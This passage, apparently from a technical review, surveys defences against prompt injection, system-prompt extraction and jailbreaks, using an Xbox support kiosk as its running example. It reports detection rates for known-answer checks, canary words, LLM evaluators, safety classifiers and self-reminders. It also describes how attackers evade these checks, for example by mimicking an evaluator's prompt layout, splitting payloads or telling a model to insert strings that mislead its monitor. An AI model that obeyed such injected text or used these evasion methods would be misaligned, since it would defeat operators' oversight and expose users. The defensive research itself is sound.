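Let ℓ(k, reply) be a loss, a number that gets smaller as the reply gets closer to k. Write x_c for a contaminated text, f for the application's model, s_t for its instruction, and y_e for the output the attacker wants. The attacker chooses x_c to maximise

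−ℓ(k, g(s_d || x_c)) − α × ℓ(y_e, f(s_t || x_c))

and the training adjusts g to minimise

−average of ℓ(k, g(s_d || x_c)) + β × average of ℓ(k, g(s_d || x))

The attacker wants the detector to repeat k and the defender doesn't, so they optimise the first term in opposite directions. The attacker's second term rewards controlling the application, and the defender's penalises false alarms. The weights α and β were both 1. The simulated attacker knows k, which a real one would not. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor, which cost $0.90 to rent.

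The researchers tested the detector on seven tasks, each with its own public dataset: finding duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, detecting spam, and summarising. Each task served as both the application's job and the attacker's goal, which gave 49 combinations. The researchers used 100 clean samples per task and 35,700 contaminated samples from nine attacks, six written by hand and three found by automated optimisation.

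The table compares DataSentinel with six other detectors. The figures are percentages averaged over the seven tasks, and recall is for NeuralExec, the most effective of the optimised attacks.

| Detector | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Known-answer detection with an ordinary model | 7 | 91 |
| Small classifier that reads a numerical summary of the text | 28 | 73 |
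| Model asked whether the text contains instructions | 95 | 74 |
| Model trained as a classifier | 72 | 66 |
| Model trained as a classifier through the same game | 53 | 71 |
| PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta | 87 | 100 |

The game can't fully explain DataSentinel's lead, since a classifier trained the same way still flagged half of the clean texts. Asking the detector to repeat a string worked fairly well even without training. But in the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 20 of them attacks, an ordinary model with these rates would catch 18 attacks and raise about 73 false alarms, compared with one or two false alarms for DataSentinel.

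The check needs one extra model call, which took 1.6 seconds on the test machine, compared with 15.3 seconds for the application's own work. A much smaller detector took 0.7 seconds and was almost as accurate.

### Where the detector fails

*DataSentinel* also reports tests with attacks designed to get past the check. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model missed between 18% and 93% of the optimisation-based attacks, depending on the application's task. DataSentinel missed at most 6% on six of the seven tasks.

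On the seventh task, sentiment classification, the detector missed 87%. The attacker there also wanted a text classified as positive or negative, so misleading text could produce the wrong answer without any instruction for the detector to follow. A kiosk visitor who falsely states that a certain repair shop is Microsoft's official partner is similarly trying to mislead without giving an instruction.

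Models that resist injected instructions make poor detectors. Two such models, trained with methods called StruQ and SecAlign, raised no false alarms but missed 99% and 95%, respectively, of attacks adapted to the check. These misses did harm even when the same model also ran the application. The missed attacks achieved the attacker's goal 5% and 4% of the time, and scores on the application's own task fell from 0.65 to 0.45 and from 0.70 to 0.50. As models become more resistant to injected instructions, developers will have less reason to use the assistant's own model as the detector.

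Later work found that an attacker who knew the scheme could cut the detection rate to 1.5% or lower, because the check and the untrusted text are in the same context.

Known-answer detection has also done badly on other datasets. In one test reported in *PromptSleuth* (2025), it raised no false alarms but missed every attack. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which tested long inputs, it flagged every clean input in all three tasks (reviewing papers, screening résumés and summarising emails). DataSentinel flagged 77% of the clean emails and 99% to 100% of the other clean inputs. It detected every attack in the papers and résumés, but only because it flagged almost everything.

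The original tests mostly used short texts, such as phone messages and single sentences. A long document may cause the detector to fail to repeat its string even when nobody has tampered with the document. Developers should therefore measure the false positive rate on inputs as long as those they expect, which for a kiosk could be a whole afternoon's transcript.

A more basic problem, which *DataSentinel* acknowledges, is that a customer's message to a chatbot normally contains instructions, whereas a web page that someone wants summarised shouldn't. If someone types "explain how to pair my controller", the detector may start explaining and fail to repeat its string, and the software will then flag an honest customer. *DataSentinel* suggests giving the detector more context, such as the chat history, although *LongPIBench* gives reason to doubt that longer input would help. On the kiosk,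 known-answer detection makes more sense for material the assistant looks up, such as a support page, than for what customers type.

### Canary words in system messages

A canary word is meant to catch extraction attacks. Vigil and Rebuff, two of the open-source detectors that Gakh and Bahsi tested, use it as follows:

1. The software generates a random string, by default 16 characters long in Vigil and eight in Rebuff, and encloses it in special characters.
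2. It places the string in front of the system message.
3. It searches each of the assistant's replies for the string and raises an alarm if it finds it.

Checking the output for the canary word needs no extra model call, and a legitimate answer about a controller is very unlikely to contain the word. But the check doesn't detect override attacks, because a response that follows the attacker's instructions, such as a pasta recipe from the Xbox assistant, won't contain it either.

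The default versions of Vigil and Rebuff caught almost none of Gakh and Bahsi's 11,000 extraction prompts. Vigil's recall was zero in all 11 attack classes. Rebuff caught about 1% in four classes and none in the others. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, disclosed its instructions but left out the canary word.

Gakh and Bahsi think the model didn't treat the canary word as part of its instructions. When an attacker asked for the "initial prompt" or "system instructions", the model started copying after the canary word. Placing the word between two sentences of the system message made no difference in Vigil and helped only slightly in Rebuff. After trying some prompts by hand, they concluded that the model treated the characters Vigil puts around the word as code comment markers and skipped what was inside.

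Their third version, tested only in Rebuff, worked much better. They ended the system message with a line telling the assistant that the canary word was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for the assistant's instructions. Average recall over the 11 classes rose to 72%. It was lowest for direct requests (41%) and requests with obfuscated spelling (42%). The other three single-family classes reached 71% or 72%, and combinations of families reached 77% to 94%. Vigil might have improved as much with the same line, so the result doesn't show that Rebuff is the better tool.

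The improved check probably still raises few false alarms. Gakh and Bahsi don't report its false positive rate separately, but they tested a combination of detectors that flagged a prompt whenever the canary word check did. That combination flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, so the canary word check alone can't have flagged more.

The drawback of this improvement is that the check now depends on the assistant following an instruction during an attack. Newer models may also treat the added line differently. Only about 2% of the prompts extracted the system message from GPT-4o, and 19% extracted it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gakh and Bahsi didn't report how often those leaks would have included a canary word.

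### A streaming check for retrieved documents

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to search a private collection of documents and add the most relevant passages, called chunks, to the context before the model answers. An attacker can try to rebuild the collection by sending many queries that get the assistant to repeat these chunks.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, propose CanaryRAG, a check for extraction attacks based on stack canaries. Stack canaries are values that a program places next to sensitive memory so that it can stop if an attack alters them. CanaryRAG inserts random strings at the beginnings of sentences in the retrieved chunks. The assistant has no reason to print these strings when it answers an ordinary question, but it will probably copy them if it copies the text.

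Chat software usually displays a reply while the model is still writing it, so a check on the finished reply would come too late. CanaryRAG therefore divides the reply into consecutive blocks B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, each at most L tokens long, where L is at least the length of the longest canary. It examines the blocks in overlapping pairs:

Wᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ || Bᵢ

If Wᵢ contains no canary, show Bᵢ₋₁ to the user. Otherwise, stop the reply.

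Suppose the canary and each block are ten tokens long, and the canary starts at the reply's seventh token. The first block contains four tokens of the canary and the second contains the other six. W₂ contains all ten, so the software stops the reply before the user has seen either block. The drawback is that an honest user sees the text one block late.

An attacker who knows about the canaries may try to keep them out of the reply. CanaryRAG therefore sends the same query in parallel to a smaller model, with an instruction to reproduce a retrieved chunk, including its canaries. The user never sees this second reply. If too many canaries are missing from it, the software flags the query on the assumption that something in it suppressed them. As with a reference key, the warning sign is a missing string.

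The table shows the percentage of attacks on a medical assistant that CanaryRAG detected, with and without the second call. Both adapted attacks were also designed to get past the second call.

| Attack | Streaming check alone | With the second call |
|---|---|---|
| Not adapted to the defence | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Adapted to keep canaries out of the reply | 51.8 | 94.1 |
| Adapted to disguise the reply | 23.4 | 95.6 |

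The streaming check alone did far better on unadapted attacks than Rebuff's improved canary. One likely reason is that CanaryRAG scatters its strings through the text the attacker wants, whereas Rebuff puts its canary in a separate line about a secret. The models and attacks also differed, so the two studies don't show how much placement matters.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much of a collection an attacker could recover. Two automated attacks made up to 1,500 attempts on each of three assistants with 500 chunks each. Without a defence, they recovered between 49.6% and 97.4% of the chunks. With CanaryRAG, they recovered between 0.2% and 8.8%, even though the software let them continue after every alarm. The defence multiplied computation by 1.9 but added almost no delay, because the two calls run at the same time.

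False alarms were rare, at 0.08% to 0.15% of harmless queries. At the higher rate, software that blocked users after a single alarm would block about 14% of honest users within 100 queries, assuming alarms were independent. Xie and colleagues suggest waiting until a user has caused several alarms. With a threshold of three, about 1 in 2,000 honest users would be blocked. This wouldn't work on a kiosk without sign-in, because the software couldn't count alarms per user.

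Real users may also have good reasons to ask for exact wording. A customer who asks to read the warranty terms would trigger the alarm if the terms contained canaries. Xie and colleagues intend the method for confidential collections, so a shop should leave canaries out of any text it is willing to make public.

### Leaks that an exact match misses

A canary alarm checks for one exact sequence of characters or tokens, so, like the five-word filter that Jawad and Brunel tested, it can miss leaks that alter the text. Encoding the system message changes the canary too. A paraphrase or translation can omit the canary and still convey every rule, because the canary has no meaning.

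Gakh and Bahsi considered searching replies for the system message itself, which would work even if the assistant left out the canary. They expect this to take more computation, and it too would miss altered text. A developer could decode common encodings before searching, but they doubt that a detector could handle every transformation a capable model can perform.

CanaryRAG's second call helps if a request for disguised output also distorts the reply in which the canaries should appear. Xie and colleagues say their disguised attacks included requests for paraphrases and summaries, but they don't report a separate detection rate for them. They also argue that paraphrase matters little, because someone who wants to copy a collection of books or technical documents needs the original wording and can't tell an accurate summary from one the model invented.

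That argument is much weaker for a system message, because a competitor can copy an assistant without the message's exact wording. An attacker doesn't need to know that a canary exists to evade it, since some models, such as GPT-5-mini, paraphrase their instructions without being asked to.

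## LLM evaluators

Chan and colleagues propose using a second LLM as an evaluator. Because it evaluates meaning, it might catch a paraphrase that a search for an exact string misses.

### The kiosk test

The procedure is as follows:

1. The software puts the original system message and the manipulated one into a prompt, which asks how unrelated their contexts are on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. It sends the prompt to the evaluator and reads the rating.
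3. If the rating is above the developer's threshold, it raises an alarm.

The evaluator was Llama-2-70b, Meta's open model from 2023. The original text was the Xbox system message, and the manipulated text described a marketing assistant that writes emails, blog posts, tweets and product descriptions. Llama rated the pair 4 out of 5. Chan and colleagues consider the evaluator's explanation of its decision a strength, and the developer's need to deploy a second model a limitation.

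A rating for one pair of texts is weak evidence of the evaluator's accuracy. Chan and colleagues don't choose a threshold, and they report no rating for a pair that should score low, such as the Xbox message and a reworded copy of it. They report in a table that the evaluator detected an instruction to ignore earlier text in all five attempts, but their written account describes only the marketing example.

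Unrelatedness is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose someone kept the Xbox message and added a line recommending a fraudulent repair shop. The two texts would be closely related and should get a low unrelatedness rating, although the added line could hurt customers far more than a marketing assistant would.

### Where the manipulated message comes from

The more serious problem is that Chan and colleagues wrote the marketing message themselves. They say they then "extracted" it for comparison, but they don't explain how. A visitor's attack leaves the stored system message unchanged, so there is no second message to extract. An evaluator that compared the stored text with a backup should rate the pair 0, even while the assistant was writing recipes.

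Asking the assistant to state its current instructions would give the evaluator unreliable evidence, because the original message is still in the context and the assistant may simply quote it. Reference keys have the same weakness, since a model can repeat instructions that it isn't following. The developer might as well ask a model directly whether the replies fit the original system message, rather than have it infer which instructions the assistant seems to be following, since the model has to judge the conversation either way.

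Comparing two texts helps when an attack edits the stored message itself, as the Haiou bundle does. Ordinary code can find every such edit, and an LLM evaluator could then help staff sort a long list of edits by how much each one changes the meaning.

### What the evaluator can read instead

A developer can avoid the problem of a missing message by giving the evaluator the original system message and some of the live conversation. The evaluator returns either a yes-or-no verdict or a score that the software compares with a threshold.

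| What the evaluator reads | What it decides | When the verdict is ready | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and the newest user message uₜ | Whether the request fits the system message | Before the reply, or while the assistant is writing it | An attack spread over several messages |
| s and the reply aₜ, with or without uₜ | Whether the reply follows the system message | After the assistant has finished | Disguised text, and anything the assistant has already done with tools |
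| s and the whole conversation | Whether the assistant has left its task | After each reply | Small changes in a long transcript |

Many published evaluators leave out s and check only for harmful content. Such an evaluator may block a request to the Xbox assistant for weapon instructions, but it would let a pasta recipe through because it is harmless.

### Judging the user's message

An evaluator that reads only the user's message can work at the same time as the assistant. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind against jailbreaks. The system sends the message to both models at once and holds back the assistant's reply. If the evaluator finds nothing harmful, it answers "No" and the system releases the reply. Otherwise the evaluator quotes the harmful part, and the user gets a refusal that names it.

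The evaluator's one-word verdict usually arrives before the assistant finishes writing. The check added no delay for more than 95% of ordinary prompts in three of the four setups tested, and for about 80% in the fourth. These figures appear to measure the time until the reply is complete, so a user may still wait longer for the first word of a streamed reply. If the assistant can issue refunds, the software also has to hold those back until the verdict arrives.

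Wang and colleagues tried two prompts for the evaluator, one to find the harmful part of the message directly and one to summarise the user's intention first. GPT-3.5 did better with the summary prompt and GPT-4 with the direct one. With the better prompt for each model, the average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak fell from 65.5% to 23.6% on GPT-3.5 and from 31.5% to 5.0% on GPT-4. The share of ordinary prompts that got an answer fell by half a percentage point on GPT-3.5 and from 97.3% to 94.6% on GPT-4.

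The averages obscure a weakness against DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, much like the payload splitting on the kiosk. With GPT-3.5, DrAttack succeeded 78% of the time without the evaluator and 71% with it. With GPT-4, the evaluator reduced its success rate from 74% to 4%. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works with one evaluator model will work with a cheaper one.

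**Checking for off-topic requests.** The Xbox assistant needs an evaluator that knows what the assistant is for. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained small classifiers for this purpose, in work led from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. They give the example of a healthcare policy chatbot that a user asks for Python code. The request is harmless but outside the chatbot's scope. For system message s and user message u, the classifier estimates

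p = probability that u is off topic, given s

and the software flags the message if p is above a threshold.

A new product has no real conversations to train on, so Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system and user messages, about half of them off topic. They trained two kinds of classifier on a subset. A cross-encoder reads both messages as one text, while a bi-encoder converts each message into numbers and then compares the numbers. The table shows results on 17,201 pairs kept out of training. The false positive rates are calculated from the other two columns, assuming exactly half the pairs were off topic. They are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

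| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 99 | 95 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini asked to classify the message | 95 | 99 | 5 |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic requests itself | 94 | 97 | 6 |
| Similarity score from an untrained model | 97 | 42 | 1 |

When instructed to stay on topic, GPT-4o caught almost as many off-topic requests as the best classifier. The classifier's main benefit was wrongly flagging far fewer legitimate questions. It also took only about 0.03 seconds per pair on a modest graphics card.

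These figures probably overstate the classifier's performance, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test messages. Chua and colleagues report consistent results on messages that other models wrote, but real customers' messages are less tidy. They also tested the classifiers on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and harmless requests, which they paired with random system messages. The better classifier's F1 score was only 0.83. That result is hard to interpret, because even harmless requests will usually be off topic for a randomly chosen assistant.

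The method needs a system message with a clear scope, which the Xbox message has. It is less reliable in conversations. If the assistant asks which console a customer owns and the customer types "the white one", the reply seems unrelated to Xbox unless the classifier also sees the question. A flag shouldn't end the session then. The assistant could say that it only helps with Xbox and ask the customer to rephrase, which takes an honest customer a few seconds and still withholds the recipe.

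**General-purpose safety classifiers.** Developers can also use ready-made classifiers, but their false positive rates depend heavily on what people ask. Wang and colleagues found that three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, let through about 99% of 805 ordinary prompts. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 855 harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. Only 13.6% got an acceptable result from the model alone, and putting Llama Guard in front of it lowered this to 2.6%. The same filter dealt correctly with 90% to 100% of harmful prompts in four test sets.

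Some classifiers have the opposite problem. In *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), the commercial detector Lakera Guard flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts but caught 50.1% of malicious ones. The baseline model in that test was the most accurate overall but flagged 43.8% of harmless prompts.

A large evaluator model usually takes longer to run than a small classifier. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured 0.038 seconds for a small classifier and 1.019 seconds for a system that calls GPT-4o mini. The slower system was more accurate on four of the five sets of mostly ordinary requests.

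### Judging the reply

An evaluator that checks the assistant's reply can detect whether an attack worked. If a visitor asks for a recipe and the assistant declines, no action is needed. The evaluator can also catch an attack that looked innocent in the user's message, since cooking instructions are easy to recognise in the reply however the visitor obtained them. Teams in the SaTML contest could use a second model to filter replies this way.

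*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared evaluators that read the input, the output or both. Reading only the input takes the least compute, because the assistant never answers a message that the evaluator blocks. Reading the output means the assistant sometimes writes a reply that the software discards. Reading both gives the evaluator the most information but also the most text to process.

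Brown and colleagues attached strings of characters, found by automated search, to 100 harmful requests. These strings made the open model Vicuna comply with 95% of the requests. An ordinary model that classified the text as safe or unsafe reduced this rate to nearly zero in each of the three arrangements. Commercial moderation services did much worse. When they read only the reply, 56% to 86% of the attacks still succeeded.

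The ordinary models wrongly flagged at most 2 of 100 harmless requests. But when Brown and colleagues added a meaningless string to each request, Vicuna flagged 91 and GPT-4 flagged none. A developer should therefore include odd-looking but harmless text, such as error logs, in the test set.

**Classifiers in commercial use.** *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude against jailbreaks. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

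*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses less computation and evaluates the reply together with the user's message. A small probe checks every exchange using the assistant model's internal signals. The software sends an exchange to a full classifier only if the probe's score is high. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't block an honest user. The table compares this system with two earlier designs.

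| Design | Computing overhead (%) | Share of real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier for every exchange | 150.0 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The final system was also the most robust in testing. Its refusal rate works out to 5 in 10,000 queries, and some of those refused may have been real attacks. These classifiers were trained to recognise dangerous material, so a developer couldn't use them unchanged to keep an Xbox assistant on topic. But they show that an evaluator can run on a very large service without annoying many users.

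An evaluator that checks the assistant's finished reply adds more delay than one that checks the user's message in parallel. It also runs too late to stop an action the assistant has already taken, such as changing a customer's email address.

### Judging the whole conversation

The main reason to show the evaluator the whole conversation is that users can persuade the assistant gradually. An evaluator that sees only "now write it out" can't tell what the user is asking for, but one that has also read the earlier messages about pasta can.

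An evaluator can miss off-topic messages even when it has more context. In *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo read a detailed system instruction, the conversation and a final user message that people had written to draw the assistant off topic. It then reasoned step by step about whether the message respected the instruction. Of the messages it flagged, 98.8% were off topic, but its recall was low: it caught only 57.6% of the off-topic messages. The model did better as an evaluator than as the assistant, although *CantTalkAboutThis* calls the added delay impractical for real chatbots. Newer models are faster and more capable, so the recall figure is mainly of historical interest.

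*Poly-Guard* (2025) compared classifiers on requests alone and on conversations, using rules from legal professional bodies. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had higher recall on conversations under all three sets of rules in the table, but its recall remained below a third.

| Rules | Recall, request alone (%) | Recall, conversation (%) | False positive rate, request alone (%) | False positive rate, conversation (%) |
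|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association | 29.6 | 31.7 | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| California Bar | 20.0 | 28.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Florida Bar | 17.9 | 25.0 | 5.4 | 0.9 |

For assistants that use tools, *LlamaFirewall* (2025) combines a small classifier with a large model that checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. Together they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell by about a tenth, from 47.7% to 42.7%.

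An evaluator that reads the whole conversation after every reply gets expensive. With 20 exchanges of 150 tokens each, it reads 150 tokens the first time, 300 the second and 3,000 the last, for a total of 31,500. Reading each exchange only once would total 3,000. As with reference-key probes, a developer could save money by reviewing the whole conversation only every fifth turn and checking single exchanges in between.

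On the shared kiosk, the evaluator may keep raising alarms about an earlier visitor's attack while the next customer asks harmless questions. After an alarm, the software should therefore start a new conversation instead of just withholding one reply.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Rebuff, one of the open-source tools that Gakh and Bahsi tested, includes an evaluator that reads only the user's message. Guided by a prompt with five worked examples, the evaluator gives the message a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the message is probably an attack. Gakh and Bahsi ran it on their collection of extraction prompts with two OpenAI models, using both Rebuff's default threshold of 0.9 and a threshold they calculated for each model.

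The last two columns apply their results to a hypothetical assistant that receives 10,000 messages, 10 of them attacks.

| Evaluator model and threshold | Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calculated threshold | 0.914 | 0.499 | 9 | 4,985 |
| GPT-3.5, default threshold | 0.885 | 0.488 | 9 | 4,875 |
| GPT-4o, calculated threshold | 0.868 | 0.021 | 9 | 210 |
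| GPT-4o, default threshold | 0.638 | 0.000 | 6 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 is useless as an evaluator because it flags half of all honest messages. Gakh and Bahsi note that it couldn't explain what a prompt injection was, and suggest that its training data contained little about the subject. GPT-4o is much better, but with the calculated threshold, only 9 of its 219 alarms (4%) would be real.

The general formula is

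share of alarms that are real = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of messages that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. In Gakh and Bahsi's own data, which consist mostly of attacks, 99.8% of GPT-4o's alarms were real.

The formula also gives the false positive rate a developer needs for half of the alarms to be real. This rate is F = πR / (1 − π), or about 0.09% with GPT-4o's recall and one attack per thousand messages. The evaluator would then raise about 9 false alarms per 10,000 messages.

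The default threshold seems to prevent false alarms with GPT-4o, but Gakh and Bahsi tested only 1,000 harmless messages. An evaluator that flags 0.3% of harmless messages would have a 5% chance of flagging none of those 1,000, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In 10,000 messages, it would raise about 30 false alarms and 6 true ones.

Gakh and Bahsi chose the calculated thresholds on the same 12,000 prompts that they used to measure the results, so an evaluator would probably do somewhat worse on new messages. A developer should choose a threshold on one set of messages and test it on another. Their paper also lists the threshold for GPT-3.5 as 0.952 in the text but 0.802 in the table.

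Strict limits on false alarms can greatly reduce recall. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a safety classifier on failures unlike those in its training data. It caught 44.1% of them at a false positive rate of 2%, and 33.7% at a rate of 0.5%. Adding a measure of how unusual the text was raised recall to 56.3% at the 2% rate, but only to 34.9% at the 0.5% rate.

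Gakh and Bahsi propose accepting an alarm from Rebuff's evaluator only if a trained classifier agrees. The classifier they tested in Vigil had a recall of 0.986 and a false positive rate of 0.050. If its mistakes were independent of GPT-4o's, both would flag an honest message only about 0.1% of the time (0.05 × 0.021). The hypothetical assistant would then have about 10 false alarms and 9 true ones. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because an honest message that triggers one model often triggers another.

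Developers also need to check the speed of such tools on realistic input. In *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Rebuff took three to five minutes on each longer prompt, and the tests timed out.

### Attacks on the evaluator

An LLM evaluator has to read an attack to judge it, so it may follow instructions in the attack. Gakh and Bahsi saw this happen without trying to cause it. When an extraction prompt dictated the opening words of the reply, the GPT-3.5 evaluator sometimes wrote those words instead of a score, and other prompts made it print its own instructions.

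Gakh and Bahsi then attacked the evaluator deliberately. They added text that imitated the layout of Rebuff's prompt, which led the evaluator to rate a harmless sentence instead of the attack and return a score of 0. The assistant received the same message and disclosed its instructions. The attack worked even with GPT-4o as the evaluator, although that model had resisted the accidental effects. They blame the way Rebuff inserts the user's text into its prompt, and conclude that a better model wouldn't fix the problem.

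Hiding the user's message from the evaluator does not stop an attacker from reaching it through the assistant. Brown and colleagues told the assistant to add a string to its reply that would mislead the evaluator. With Vicuna as both assistant and evaluator, 67% of these attacks succeeded when the evaluator read only the reply, and the evaluator blocked none of those that got past the assistant. The success rate was 21% when the evaluator also read the user's message. Reading that message exposed the evaluator directly to the attacker, but also gave it more evidence of the attack.

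A kiosk visitor would find this attack difficult. Brown and colleagues calculated the misleading strings with a method that requires access to an evaluator model's internal workings, and the assistant didn't always copy the strings correctly. GPT-4 was also harder to mislead. When they optimised a string against the assistant and an open evaluator together but used GPT-4 as the evaluator, at most 10% of attacks succeeded.

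Training can make an evaluator more resistant to attack. Wang and colleagues trained a small open model on GPT-4's verdicts for about 39,000 prompts. One of their attacks searched for text that would make an evaluator return a verdict of "safe". It succeeded every time against Llama Guard but 8% to 9% of the time against their models. Their models name the harmful part or the user's intention before giving a verdict, whereas Llama Guard gives the verdict first. Wang and colleagues think giving the verdict last helps, although the training data also differed. In a separate test with injected instructions, 17% to 21% of attacks still misled the trained models.

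### Reading the verdict safely

The software should accept only a small set of answers from the evaluator, such as "allow" and "block", or a single number from 0 to 1. Code can then read the verdict without interpreting prose. If the developer also wants the explanation that Chan and colleagues value, the evaluator can put it in a separate field for staff to read, and the code that makes the decision should ignore it.

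The code also needs a rule for when the evaluator returns something other than a valid score. Rebuff's software produced an error when it received text instead of a number. Gakh and Bahsi say in one part of their paper that they scored such cases 0, which lets the message through, and in another that they scored them 1, which blocks it. They recommend blocking. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the evaluator by confusing it into giving an unreadable answer.

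If the software blocks replies whenever the evaluator fails, every customer would see a refusal after an ordinary problem such as a network fault. The software could retry once before it raises the alarm and, if the fault continues, show a message that the assistant is temporarily unavailable.

These two rules don't help when the evaluator returns a valid but wrong answer, as it did when the imitated layout produced a score of 0. Gakh and Bahsi suggest removing from the user's text any line breaks and any labels that separate the parts of the evaluator's prompt, but they acknowledge that an attacker could use different labels with the same meaning. A developer could also send the user's text as a separate message to keep it out of the evaluator's instructions, but the evaluator would still have to judge that text rather than obey it.

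## Self-reminders

Unlike reference keys and LLM evaluators, a self-reminder is meant to prevent attacks rather than detect them. The developer's software adds one piece of text before each user message and another after it, then sends the result to the model. Write r₁ and r₂ for the two pieces and || for joining texts. The model's newest input changes from uₜ to

r₁ || uₜ || r₂

Xie and colleagues introduced self-reminders in their 2023 paper on role-play jailbreaks, to make ChatGPT refuse harmful requests. Chan and colleagues kept the structure and replaced the safety text with the kiosk assistant's task.

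| | Safety version | Kiosk version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | Be a responsible ChatGPT, produce nothing harmful or misleading, and answer the query responsibly | Be an Xbox support agent, give no answers unrelated to Xbox, and answer the query in a friendly, concise way |
| Middle | The user's message, unchanged | The user's message, unchanged |
| After the message | "Remember", followed by the first instruction again | "Remember", followed by the first instruction again |

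The kiosk reminder gives the model no new information, because the role and the restriction are already in the system message. It only changes how often and where they appear in the context.

### Why a reminder might help

The closing half puts the developer's rule after the attacker's text, so the last instruction the kiosk assistant reads is the developer's rather than the visitor's. There is some evidence that this position matters. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) hid malicious instructions in material that a model had to process, such as emails and news articles. They compared three positions on four models, and instructions at the end of the material succeeded most often. They suspect that models learn this bias in training, because most training examples have the instruction at the end.

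Xie and colleagues give a different explanation, based on framing. Many jailbreaks work by putting the model into a "mode" with its own rules, as the DAN persona does. If the outermost text establishes a responsible mode, they argue, a persona described inside it should have less influence. They took the idea from psychology, where people use reminders to keep to an intended behaviour, but the analogy is not evidence that a language model works the same way.

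Xie and colleagues tested each half of the reminder on its own. Neither worked as well as both together, and the opening half protected better than the closing half. If recency were the whole explanation, the closing half should have done better. They suggest that the opening half benefits from training prompts that begin by telling the model what it is.

The kiosk's software puts the reminder inside the user message, so a model trained to rank instructions by role may treat it as something the user wrote. The closing half could still take priority under a rule that favors the later of two instructions of equal rank, like the one Guo and colleagues used in their checks. A developer could also send the reminder as a separate developer message, which would rank higher. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, a 2026 study, splits the reminder,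 putting the opening half with the system message and the closing half in the user's turn.

### Tests against jailbreaks

Xie and colleagues combined their 58 jailbreak prompts with ten harmful requests to make 580 attacks. They ran each attack five times with the reminder and five times without it, so each figure below is based on 2,900 replies. They used two automatic methods to judge whether an attack had succeeded, and checked the replies themselves when the two results differed.

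| Model | Success without reminder (%) | Success with reminder (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.21 | 19.34 | 71 |
| GPT-4 | 20.00 | 4.65 | 77 |
| Llama-2 | 14.17 | 4.97 | 65 |
| Vicuna | 86.69 | 69.62 | 20 |

This is a large effect for a few sentences of text, but the protection is far from complete. On GPT-3.5, about 112 of the 580 attacks still succeeded in a typical run, and an attacker could copy prompts from a public website and try them one after another.

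The results varied little across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 with the reminder. But the runs repeated the same attacks, so this consistency doesn't show how well the reminder would work against new ones. Xie and colleagues had selected the prompts for their success against GPT-3.5, which may partly explain why the other safety-trained models did better even without the reminder.

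On GPT-4 with the reminder, five of the ten requests never succeeded, while the other five succeeded between 6% and 15% of the time. Xie and colleagues found openly toxic requests, such as one for a blackmail letter, easier to defend against than requests for misinformation. They suggest that model makers may have concentrated on openly harmful requests in training, and that such requests often contain a word that reveals the intent. Neither reason applies to harmless requests, such as one for a pasta recipe.

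**Other wordings.** The reminder also worked with a warning tone and with a praising tone, and praise did slightly better. Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write five more versions, all of which lowered the attack success rate. Finally, they improved the wording by automated search:

1. The software tests a reminder on 370 training attacks, which use different jailbreak prompts and requests from the main test.
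2. It shows GPT-4 five attacks that got through and asks why the reminder failed.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the reminder to address those reasons.
4. The software repeats this up to ten times, or stops when fewer than 5% of the training attacks succeed.

The resulting reminder lowered the success rate considerably further. A developer could run the same search with off-topic requests in place of harmful ones.

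Xie and colleagues tested the reminder against two attacks they wrote to defeat it, both of which told the model to disregard any instructions outside the user's text. The reminder generally held up against both, although the success rate depended on how the attack was worded. This is a modest test, because they had designed the defence themselves and tried only two attacks, whereas a determined attacker would write many and keep the ones that worked.

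### Attacks that include an earlier reply

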